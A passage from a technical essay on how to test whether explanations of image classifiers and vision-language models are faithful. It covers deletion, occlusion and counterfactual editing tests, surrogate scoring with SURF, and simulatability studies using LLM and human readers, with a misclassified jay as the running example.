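The jay that a classifier labelled "little blue heron" illustrates this. Text-To-Concept's phrase, "bird in motion", has a slightly negative directional score but a deletion total of 0.775, not far below the 1.029 for "wetland habitat". The insertion totals separate the two phrases much better, at 0.032 for "bird in motion" and 0.371 for "wetland habitat".

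### Why most phrases about a class score below zero

The negative rate for random phrases may be high because the classifier does not use most of these attributes, or because the aligner puts many phrases in the wrong place.

Geometry could also be responsible. If the photograph already fits its class very well, rotating z in almost any direction will lower the logit, even toward an attribute that the classifier uses.

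Results on misclassified images fit this account. A photograph of a jay presumably fits "little blue heron" less well than a photograph of a heron does, so z has more room to improve. On 100 images that ResNet-50 misclassified, the negative rate for random phrases was 65.0%, compared with 85.5% in the main test, and FaithTrace's mean score was 0.083, compared with 0.060. There is no obvious reason why explanations of mistakes should be more faithful, so the score probably depends partly on how well the image fits the class. It is therefore safer to compare methods on the same images than to compare scores between images.

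Testing phrases written for an unrelated class would help separate the causes. If phrases about teapots also scored below zero for about 85% of bird photographs, the high negative rate would be mostly geometric and therefore weak evidence about the bird phrases.

### Covering part of the picture

Tests that change the photograph don't use the aligner. The simplest covers the region that an explanation mentions. Wojciechowski and colleagues used this test to evaluate their pipeline, which turns neuron names into a paragraph. Annotators read each explanation and covered the parts of the image it mentioned with white rectangles, up to half of the image. The researchers then classified the covered image. They also ran the opposite test, in which annotators left only the mentioned parts visible.

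In a third test, annotators read the explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of names. The researchers then switched those neurons off. The table shows how often each change altered the label. The captioning system describes the picture without any information about the classifier.

| Source of the explanation | Mentioned parts covered (higher is better) | Everything else covered (lower is better) | Chosen neurons switched off (higher is better) |
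| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron-name pipeline | 88% | 66% | 66% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% | 19% |
| Captioning system | 50% | 80% | 20% |

The pipeline does best on all three, but covering what an ordinary caption mentions already changes half the labels. The classifier, a ResNet-18, was only 41.4% accurate, so its predictions may have been easy to change.

The covering tests also favour long explanations. The pipeline's paragraphs mention many objects and often give positions such as "the lower half", while the other systems write one short sentence. For the pipeline, annotators probably covered more of the picture in the first test and left more of it visible in the second, which would improve the pipeline's results in both. Covering an equal area at random would show how much of the difference comes from area, but Wojciechowski and colleagues don't report such a control.

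In the neuron test, GPT-4 had written the pipeline's paragraphs from the same kind of names that appeared in the annotators' list. The annotators could therefore find the right neurons by matching words, which they couldn't do with the other explanations. The result shows that the paragraphs preserve the names of influential neurons, but those names could still be wrong.

A more basic criticism, from Yamauchi and colleagues, is that an annotator would cover nearly the same pixels to test "snake body" as to test "scaly texture", so both phrases would get nearly the same score even if the classifier relied only on the texture. Covering also works poorly for attributes with no clear location, such as the relationship between two parts. The "bright red glow" in the turtle photograph that a classifier labelled "volcano" would be just as hard to cover.

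### Objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to deletion tests for two reasons. First, it is unclear what should replace the deleted part, since the replacement has to remove one concept completely without affecting others. Second, the result may be unlike anything in the training data, and a network can behave unpredictably on such inputs. They found that four concept methods had used five different deletion measures, from painting pixels grey to setting a concept's strength to zero. They argue that both objections also apply to deletions inside the network, which would include LAD's deletion score.

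There is good evidence for the objection about replacements. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used deletion to compare more than 15 heatmap methods on ResNet-50, and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They also proved that the best method can change with the replacement even for a linear model. For example, suppose a score is 3A + B, where pixel A is 1 and pixel B is 5. Setting A to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting B to zero lowers it by 5, so B seems more important. Adding 0.5 to A raises the score by 1.5, while adding 0.5 to B raises it by only 0.5, so A seems more important.

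Picard and colleagues also measured how well each replacement removed information and how unusual it made the image for the network. None of the existing replacements, including filling the gap with an inpainting model, did well on both measures. Their own replacement comes from a synthetic image that makes every feature just before the last layer close to zero. This replacement improves the trade-off, but each classifier needs its own synthetic image.

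Their insertion test starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. The rankings were more stable in this test, but 80% of the score came from images very unlike real ones, so stable rankings alone do not show that a test is reliable.

An example from *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows how covering part of an image can mislead. Covering a garden spider in a photograph changed the classifier's top label for several nearby patches of web to "garden spider". This could suggest that the classifier treats a web as a sign of the spider, but the paper concluded that the natural web alone did not explain the change, after comparing the result with a version in which an image editor had removed the spider. The example is a single photograph, and the cause of the change remains unknown.

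Because of these problems, Kumar and Ahuja don't use deletion. That is reasonable for a score meant to rank methods, but comparing a deletion with a matched control can still be useful. If a white rectangle over the orange breast changes the label far more often than one of equal area elsewhere on the bird, the rectangle itself can't be the only cause.

The feature-space tests partly avoid the second objection, because a linear last layer behaves predictably however far z moves, and the steps are at most 32% of z's length. But nobody has shown that a real change to the photograph would move z along v̂_t.

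Where the change is made also matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on an image and on a copy without a particular cue. They then replaced the features at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but much less in later ones, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Deleting late features at the seeds' location could therefore have little effect even if the seeds had determined the label, a problem that changing the photograph avoids.

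### Editing the attribute an explanation mentions

Modern image editors can change a texture while keeping the shape, which a white rectangle can't do. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, used this to test how VLMs explain their own answers. Their method, EDCT, has four stages:

1. The VLM answers a question about an image and then explains its answer.
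2. An LLM finds the visual feature that the explanation presents as the main reason, and writes an instruction for changing it.
3. An image editor changes the feature and tries to keep everything else the same.
4. The VLM answers the same question about the edited image and explains again. An LLM judge gives one point if the new answer is consistent with the edit and one point if the new explanation reflects it. The final score is the product of the two, so it is 1 only if the model passes both checks.

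In one example, a VLM said the sport in an image was rugby because the ball was oval. The editor replaced the ball with a round one, but the VLM still answered "rugby" and described an oval ball, so it scored 0. If the edit worked, this is strong evidence against the explanation, because the second description can't have come from the ball's shape.

On 120 questions, average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the scores depend on which LLM writes the instructions and judges the answers. When Qwen3-235B did this instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555, about equal to the second-best model's score in the original comparison. Switching the image editor changed the score by at most 0.03.

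The edits can also change too much. One of the worked examples in the prompt replaces a firefighter's hose with a cello and also changes the firefighter from a man to a woman. If the answer then changed, we couldn't tell which edit caused it.

The first version also assumed that changing the main reason for an answer should change the answer. This can fail when a model has several good reasons. For example, a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise the car without headlights.

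Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) corrected this in a newer version of *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. An unchanged answer now passes if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation doesn't mention the removed feature.

The newer version also checks each edit. A detector and a segmentation model outline the target, and the edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside did. The second limit is loose, since an edit can pass even if more than a quarter of the surroundings changed, but the automatic check agreed with one human annotator on 90% of 128 edits and with another on 95%. In the 88 cases where the annotators agreed on whether the model had passed, EDCT's result matched theirs in 83.

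On 300 new questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 and five other models scored from 0.44 to 0.57. All six are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current models may do better. The models tended to do better on answers than on explanations. They sometimes corrected the answer but still cited evidence that was no longer there.

Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but take a pass to mean only that the test found no inconsistency. This caution is right because an edit often adds new evidence as well as removing the old. In another example, a VLM's explanation identified a cat's breed by its coat, and the editor gave the cat a Siamese coat. A model that had relied on face shape might still change its answer, because a Siamese coat is a strong sign of another breed.

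### Using edits on a plain classifier

A plain classifier can't answer questions or explain its predictions in words, so the phrase has to come from a method such as FaithTrace. The first two stages of EDCT become much simpler, because the phrase already names the attribute to change. The last stage no longer needs a judge, since the logits can be read directly. This removes much of EDCT's variation, although an LLM may still have to write the editing instructions.

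Wang and Lu already measure a cue's effect on a classifier this way, as the drop in the predicted class's logit when they remove the cue from an image. They discard edits that failed, changed other content or left obvious traces. They also keep only the cues whose removal lowers the logit by more than a set amount. This last filter suits a study of how known cues spread through a network, but a test of explanations must also keep the cues that had no effect, because those are the ones the explanations got wrong.

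Each edit also needs a control. As an invented example, suppose "brambling" leads its nearest rival by a margin of 3.0, and an editor makes three separate versions of the photograph:

| Edit | New margin | Drop | Drop beyond the control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the sky redrawn (control) | 2.7 | 0.3 | |
| Seeds removed | 2.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Orange plumage made grey | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

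Here the prediction depends on the orange plumage and not noticeably on the seeds. Grey is a better choice than red, which could add evidence for another bird, such as a house finch. In practice, one would make several versions of each edit, because a single version might contain a flaw.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) shows why the controls matter. It erased objects from 100 photographs to find out how often VLMs reported an object because of its surroundings. A detector still found the erased object in 20 of the photographs, perhaps because of traces such as shadows. Excluding those 20 lowered the average measure of reliance on context across 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228, but hardly changed the models' ranking.

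Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated the whole cycle in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, guesses which attributes a vision model relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and revises it based on the model's scores. They evaluated SAIA on 130 recognition systems they had built with known biases, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds that are not on a beach.

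Researchers could also use such systems to evaluate the editing test, which should find the planted attribute and reject the others. The systems are artificial, though, because a separate program checks for the beach and lowers the score.

Redundant cues are still hard to find. Li and colleagues built five more systems that responded strongly if either of two attributes was present, such as a wooden bench or a bench on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in only 20% of them, compared with 80% when the system needed both together. An editing test that changes one attribute at a time would have the same difficulty, because the other attribute would keep the score high. To find both, one would have to edit them separately and together.

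Yamauchi and colleagues' tests of FaithTrace change only the features, so a test that edits the images would provide independent evidence. The test would be especially useful if it covered the top phrases from FaithTrace, TEXTER and Text-To-Concept, along with random phrases from the same bank. FaithTrace would have no built-in advantage, because the test would not use its aligner.

### A check for the wetland explanation

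The misclassified jay is a good case for such a test because a background is easier to replace than a texture. One would cut out the jay and paste it, at the same size and position, onto pictures of 50 wetlands without herons, 50 dry places with colours similar to the wetlands, and 50 dry places with other colours. Every picture would have the same kind of pasted edge, so the edge couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

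For each picture, one would subtract the logit for "jay" from the logit for "little blue heron". A positive result means the classifier scores the heron higher. The table shows three possible sets of averages, with invented numbers.

| Wetlands | Dry places, similar colours | Dry places, other colours | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | The wetland caused the error |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | The colours caused the error |
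| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | The background did not cause the error |

In the second and third cases, "wetland habitat" would be the wrong explanation. If the average were negative even for the new wetlands, the test would be inconclusive, because the pasting or some detail of the original background might have affected the result.

One would also have to look at the jay and heron logits separately, because a wetland could lower the jay logit by making the jay harder to see, without adding evidence for a heron. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) pasted 44 seals onto 15 backgrounds each. The detector missed the seal in 6.4% of the 660 pictures overall, but in 31.8% of those with a beach, where sand sometimes obscured the animal. The wetland explanation therefore holds only if the heron logit is also higher on wetlands than on dry backgrounds.

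This check would explain the classification of only one photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues suggest more broadly that the classifier has learned to associate wetlands with herons. One could test this by pasting 100 correctly classified jays onto the same three sets of backgrounds and counting how many the classifier labels as herons in each set.

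## Scoring an explanation by predicting the model from it

It should be possible to predict a classifier's output from a faithful explanation. A prediction test checks this by giving the explanation to a predictor, which can be a formula, a language model or a person. The test needs no edited photographs, and its single score covers the whole explanation instead of one attribute.

### An explanation, a surrogate and a loss

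Kumar and Ahuja, who reject deletion tests, give the formal version. The explanation E(x) is whatever a method reports about image x. A surrogate s is a rule that turns the explanation into an output, and a loss d measures how far this output is from the model's own. A method's error is the average, over many images, of

d(model(x), s(E(x)))

A method is completely faithful if its surrogate reproduces the model's output for every image.

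The result depends heavily on the choice of surrogate and loss, so Kumar and Ahuja make three demands:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation that a reader must do mentally. If getting from the concepts to the output takes a neural network, the reader still doesn't know how the model reached its prediction.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance given to each concept. Otherwise a method could report false importances without any penalty.
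- The loss should cover all the classes, and not only the predicted one.

The measures introduced with two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, fail all three requirements. ICE's measure rebuilds the feature vector from the concept scores and feeds it to the classifier's last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild the vector. Neither measure uses the concepts' importances.

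Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts each class's logit with a sum:

predicted logit_c = Σ_k (importance of concept k for class c) × (score of concept k)

SURF's formula has the same form as the classifier's last layer. The logit w_c · z equals the length of w_c times the dot product of z with the unit vector in the direction of w_c. One can therefore treat the last layer as an explanation with one concept per class, where each concept's importance is the length of w_c. SURF's formula then reproduces the logits exactly, apart from the constant for each class, without any training.

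SURF reports two errors. The logit error is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual logits. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual probabilities, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

### The right label from the wrong output

In the toy classifier from the first section, the logits were 5 for "brambling" and 3 for "house finch". Suppose an explanation gives two concepts for each bird:

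| Class | Concept | Score | Importance | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| brambling | orange breast | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| brambling | white rump | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| house finch | conical beak | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| house finch | red head | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The predicted logits are 4 and 3.5, so the surrogate's top label is also "brambling", and it would get a perfect score on a test that compares only the top labels. But the logit error is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The classifier gives "brambling" a probability of 88% and the surrogate gives it 62%, so the probability error is 0.26.

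This difference can lead a reader to predict the wrong label when the image changes. If the breast were duller and its score fell to 1.5, the surrogate's brambling logit would drop by 0.75 to 3.25, below the house finch's 3.5, so a reader would expect a new label. But even if the importance of 1.5 were correct, the classifier's own logit would fall only to 4.25, and the label would stay the same.

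Each error can also miss a problem that the other detects. For example, multiplying all four importances by 4 gives predicted logits of 16 and 14. Both logits are wrong by 11, but the gap between them is 2, as in the classifier, so the probability error is 0.

### Testing the measures with random explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose faithfulness ranking they knew in advance. The model was a ResNet-50 they had trained further on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. The first explanation was the model's last layer, which is perfectly faithful. The second had the same directions but random importances between 0 and 1, and the third had random directions as well. The table shows the probability error, with the share of matching top labels in brackets.

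| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |

Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. ICE's measure can't detect false importances, and ConceptSHAP's measure scores the random explanation higher than the perfect one. The network ConceptSHAP trains can apparently decode random directions, much as the last layer of a CBM can decode random concepts.

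In SURF's middle result, the surrogate matched 97.5% of the labels but got the probabilities badly wrong. The result also shows a weakness of the probability error, which depends on the overall size of the importances as well as their proportions. The random importances were mostly too small, so the predicted logit for the correct class was off by 83% on average. Small logits give all 101 classes nearly equal probabilities, which scores about as badly as a random answer. An explanation with importances in perfect proportion, but all a sixth of the right size, would probably score almost as badly.

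### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods that find unnamed directions in a classifier's features, allowing each method five concepts per class. The rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ranking of the classes matches the model's.

| Method | Top label matches | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |
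| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |

CRAFT, the method that traced the "shovel" error to ski pants, matches 90.6% of the labels, but its probability error is about the same as that of the fully random explanation. ICE matches almost all the labels and still has a probability error of 0.628. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods, including the sparse autoencoder, is faithful.

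They give two reasons. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "piano" were not fitted to images of birds, but they still have to produce the right piano logit for a photograph of a bird. Second, most of the methods don't choose concepts and importances that add up to the logits.

The second reason is partly that neither method measures importance in logit units. ICE's importance is the share of images in which a small step toward the concept raises the logit, and CRAFT's is based on shares of the output's variance. Rescaling might remove some of the error, but not all of it, because multiplying every importance by the same number doesn't change the order of the classes, which both methods get badly wrong.

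The treatment of whatever the concepts miss also affects the score. MCD and HU-MCD assign it to a residual that nobody can interpret. The benchmark sets this residual to zero because a reader would never see it. That may explain why an earlier version of Kumar and Ahuja's paper reported a probability error of only 0.079 for MCD.

The results on other networks were no better. With VGG11, an older classifier, even the sparse autoencoder had a probability error of 0.567 and matched only 62.4% of the labels. For a network that estimates age from a face, the autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. Adding concepts didn't reliably help ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO or ConceptSHAP, which improved only slightly or got worse on at least one error measure.

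SURF applies only to the last layer, and it takes the concept scores as given. As with LAD's scores, swapping the names of two concepts wouldn't change the result. SURF also doesn't test whether a concept score comes from the part of the image to which the explanation attributes it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tested transformers that classify birds by adding up evidence from separate parts. When a part's pixels were replaced with a plain colour, the existing models still assigned that part 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the picture. An explanation can therefore add up to the right logit and still mislead its reader about where the evidence was.

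### From weighted concepts to three phrases

Yamauchi and colleagues' FaithTrace returns a few phrases for one class, with no weights, so SURF can't score its output unless someone adds three things.

The first is a score for how strongly each phrase applies to the image. The aligner's cosine similarity is an obvious candidate. The second is an importance for each phrase, which could be the directional score. But that score is the change in the logit per unit of movement in z, so multiplying it by a cosine similarity doesn't give a value in logits, and one would have to fit a conversion factor on other images. The directional score also varies between images of the same class, while SURF's importances are fixed, so one would need to average it across images.

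The third is a set of phrases for every other class. With three phrases for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the explanation would have 3,000 phrases, far too many to read. A practical compromise would be to score only the predicted class and its closest rivals, but this would not meet Kumar and Ahuja's third demand.

Fitting the weights by regression would be easier, but the test would then measure how well the regression works rather than whether the method's own importances are right. The test would also need a comparison with the same number of random phrases, because enough random concepts can reproduce a classifier's outputs.

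A reader can predict the label from FaithTrace's phrases simply by guessing which class they describe. An LLM wrote most of the phrases from the name of the predicted class, so they often reveal it. For the test to be fair, the reader must not see the explanation of the image whose label they are predicting.

### Language models as readers

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, follow this rule. They measure simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs after studying its explanations. Their readers are LLMs, because a large comparison with people would cost too much. Each experiment has three phases:

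1. The LLM reads a description of the task, such as guessing a person's profession from a short biography. It may also get a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. It reads 20 texts with the classifier's labels, sometimes with the concepts behind each label.
3. It predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's. The classifier is wrong on half of the texts, so an LLM that always gave the true answer would score about 50%.

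All the data is text: biographies, two collections of film reviews, and tweets sorted by emotion. The LLM is given each concept as a short list of the words that activate it most, with a sign from "- -" to "+ +" showing its importance. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini in 24,560 settings. The table shows the average effect of each way of finding concepts.

| Source of the concepts | Change in score compared with no explanation, in percentage points |
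| --- | --- |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | +7.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | +3.9 |
| Independent component analysis | +3.5 |
| Single neurons | +2.1 |
| Principal component analysis | −1.8 |
| Singular value decomposition | −2.8 |

The scores vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 12 to 15 points, but NMF also ranked first with two Gemini models. The LLM did worse with explanations from the last two methods than with no explanation.

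NMF is also the technique behind ICE and CRAFT, which did badly on SURF. This doesn't contradict the ConSim result. ConSim finds one set of concepts for all the classes, so it avoids the problem of piano concepts on pictures of birds. It also tests only predictions of the top label, which ICE and CRAFT mostly got right in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark too. The two tests used different kinds of data, and nobody has run both on the same image classifier.

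Poché and colleagues found that their simulatability scores had rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.46 with four measures of faithfulness and tended to be higher for simpler explanations. They conclude that simulatability reflects a trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity. They also warn that people might rank the methods differently.

### People as readers

*VisionLogic* (2025) describes a similar test with people and a vision model. Participants study images together with explanations and the model's predictions. They then see new images without either and predict the model's output, even if they think that output is wrong. A control group gets no explanations.

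Most user studies instead test whether explanations help people with the task itself. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) had people identify dog breeds with the help of an AI system whose predictions were sometimes wrong. Participants saw either a heatmap alone or a heatmap with a written explanation by GPT-4o. The written explanations made people more confident, especially when the system was right, but not more accurate overall. They also led people to accept more of the wrong predictions.

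This fits the greyscale experiment in the first section, where explanations made failing systems seem more competent. Doctors may be affected too. In a *Nature Medicine* study reported by the health technology news site DHInsights (2026), primary care physicians and laypeople judged pictures of skin lesions with various kinds of AI help, including LLM explanations. The study found that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

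Neither study measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a mistake should make the mistake easier to reject, since someone who learns that the system chose "little blue heron" because of the wetland has a reason to look at the bird again. But a convincing explanation makes people agree with the system more often, and if they can see its label, their agreement could be mistaken for understanding the system. *VisionLogic* and ConSim avoid this problem by hiding the label during the test.

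### When the reader already knows the answer

A capable reader can often guess a classifier's label without an explanation, by recognising what is in the picture or text. In ConSim, explanations changed GPT-4o-mini's score by less than 2 points on average when it could see the real class names. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", the best explanations raised the score by 4 to 15 points, depending on the prompt.

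In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this with four smaller LLMs. Given only the task and the class names, the LLMs matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several data sets. Correct answers can account for at most 50 points of that, so the LLMs must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Some of the same texts are evidently hard for both the LLMs and the classifier. On one set of film reviews, the LLMs gave the true label over 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time.

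Adding concept explanations raised the scores of three of the LLMs by only about 1 to 3 points, and most kinds of explanation lowered the fourth's score. Telling an LLM to imitate the classifier even when the two disagreed generally lowered the LLM's score.

Hiding the class names creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues added an explanation that uses the class names themselves as concepts, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. This reveals what Class_0 is, so the LLM can classify the texts by itself, but it doesn't help anyone understand the classifier. When the names were hidden, this explanation beat every real method, scoring 2.2 points above the sparse autoencoder and 13.8 above no explanation.

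LLM-written concept banks make this shortcut especially easy. A reader who sees "croaking near water" next to Class_7 will guess that the class is frogs, and "arthropod fossil", one of FaithTrace's phrases, is almost a synonym for trilobite. Such phrases would raise the score even if they had no influence on the classifier, so a test with hidden class names needs random phrases from the same bank for comparison.

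The most basic control is to measure the reader's score without explanations and count only the improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models that explain their own answers, divides this by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (score with explanations − score without) / (1 − score without)

If explanations raise the score from 0.70 to 0.76, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.30, or 0.2. A negative gain means that the explanations misled the reader. The measure becomes noisy when the reader already scores close to 1 without them. Explanations of a predictable model also get little gain, so a low gain may mean that there was little left to explain. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a language model in a way that made its behaviour more regular, and the accuracy of predictions made without explanations rose from 73.0% to 78.5%.

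Poché and colleagues also recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, using several LLMs, and choosing tasks that are new or difficult. Made-up classes, such as the cartoon robots called "Glorp" and "Drent", would make most of the reader's prior knowledge useless. The LLMs in their study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A current model might follow the instructions better, but it would also have more prior knowledge of the task.

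Another option is to predict a change in the output instead of a label, because general knowledge about birds isn't enough to predict how far a logit will fall. Tomczyk and colleagues compared the evidence that explanations assigned to each part with the effect of removing that part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for their own model, which processes each part separately, and at most 0.34 for the others.

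The jay labelled "little blue heron" suggests a good way to test explanations of an ordinary image classifier. Readers would study photographs of jays and herons with the classifier's labels, then predict its labels for new photographs, half of which it mislabels. While studying, one group would also see FaithTrace's phrases, another would see random phrases from the same bank, and a third would see none. Readers relying on general knowledge would predict "jay" for a jay in a wetland. If the classifier really relies on wetlands, readers who have seen the phrase "wetland habitat" should correctly predict "heron" for those pictures more often than the other two groups.
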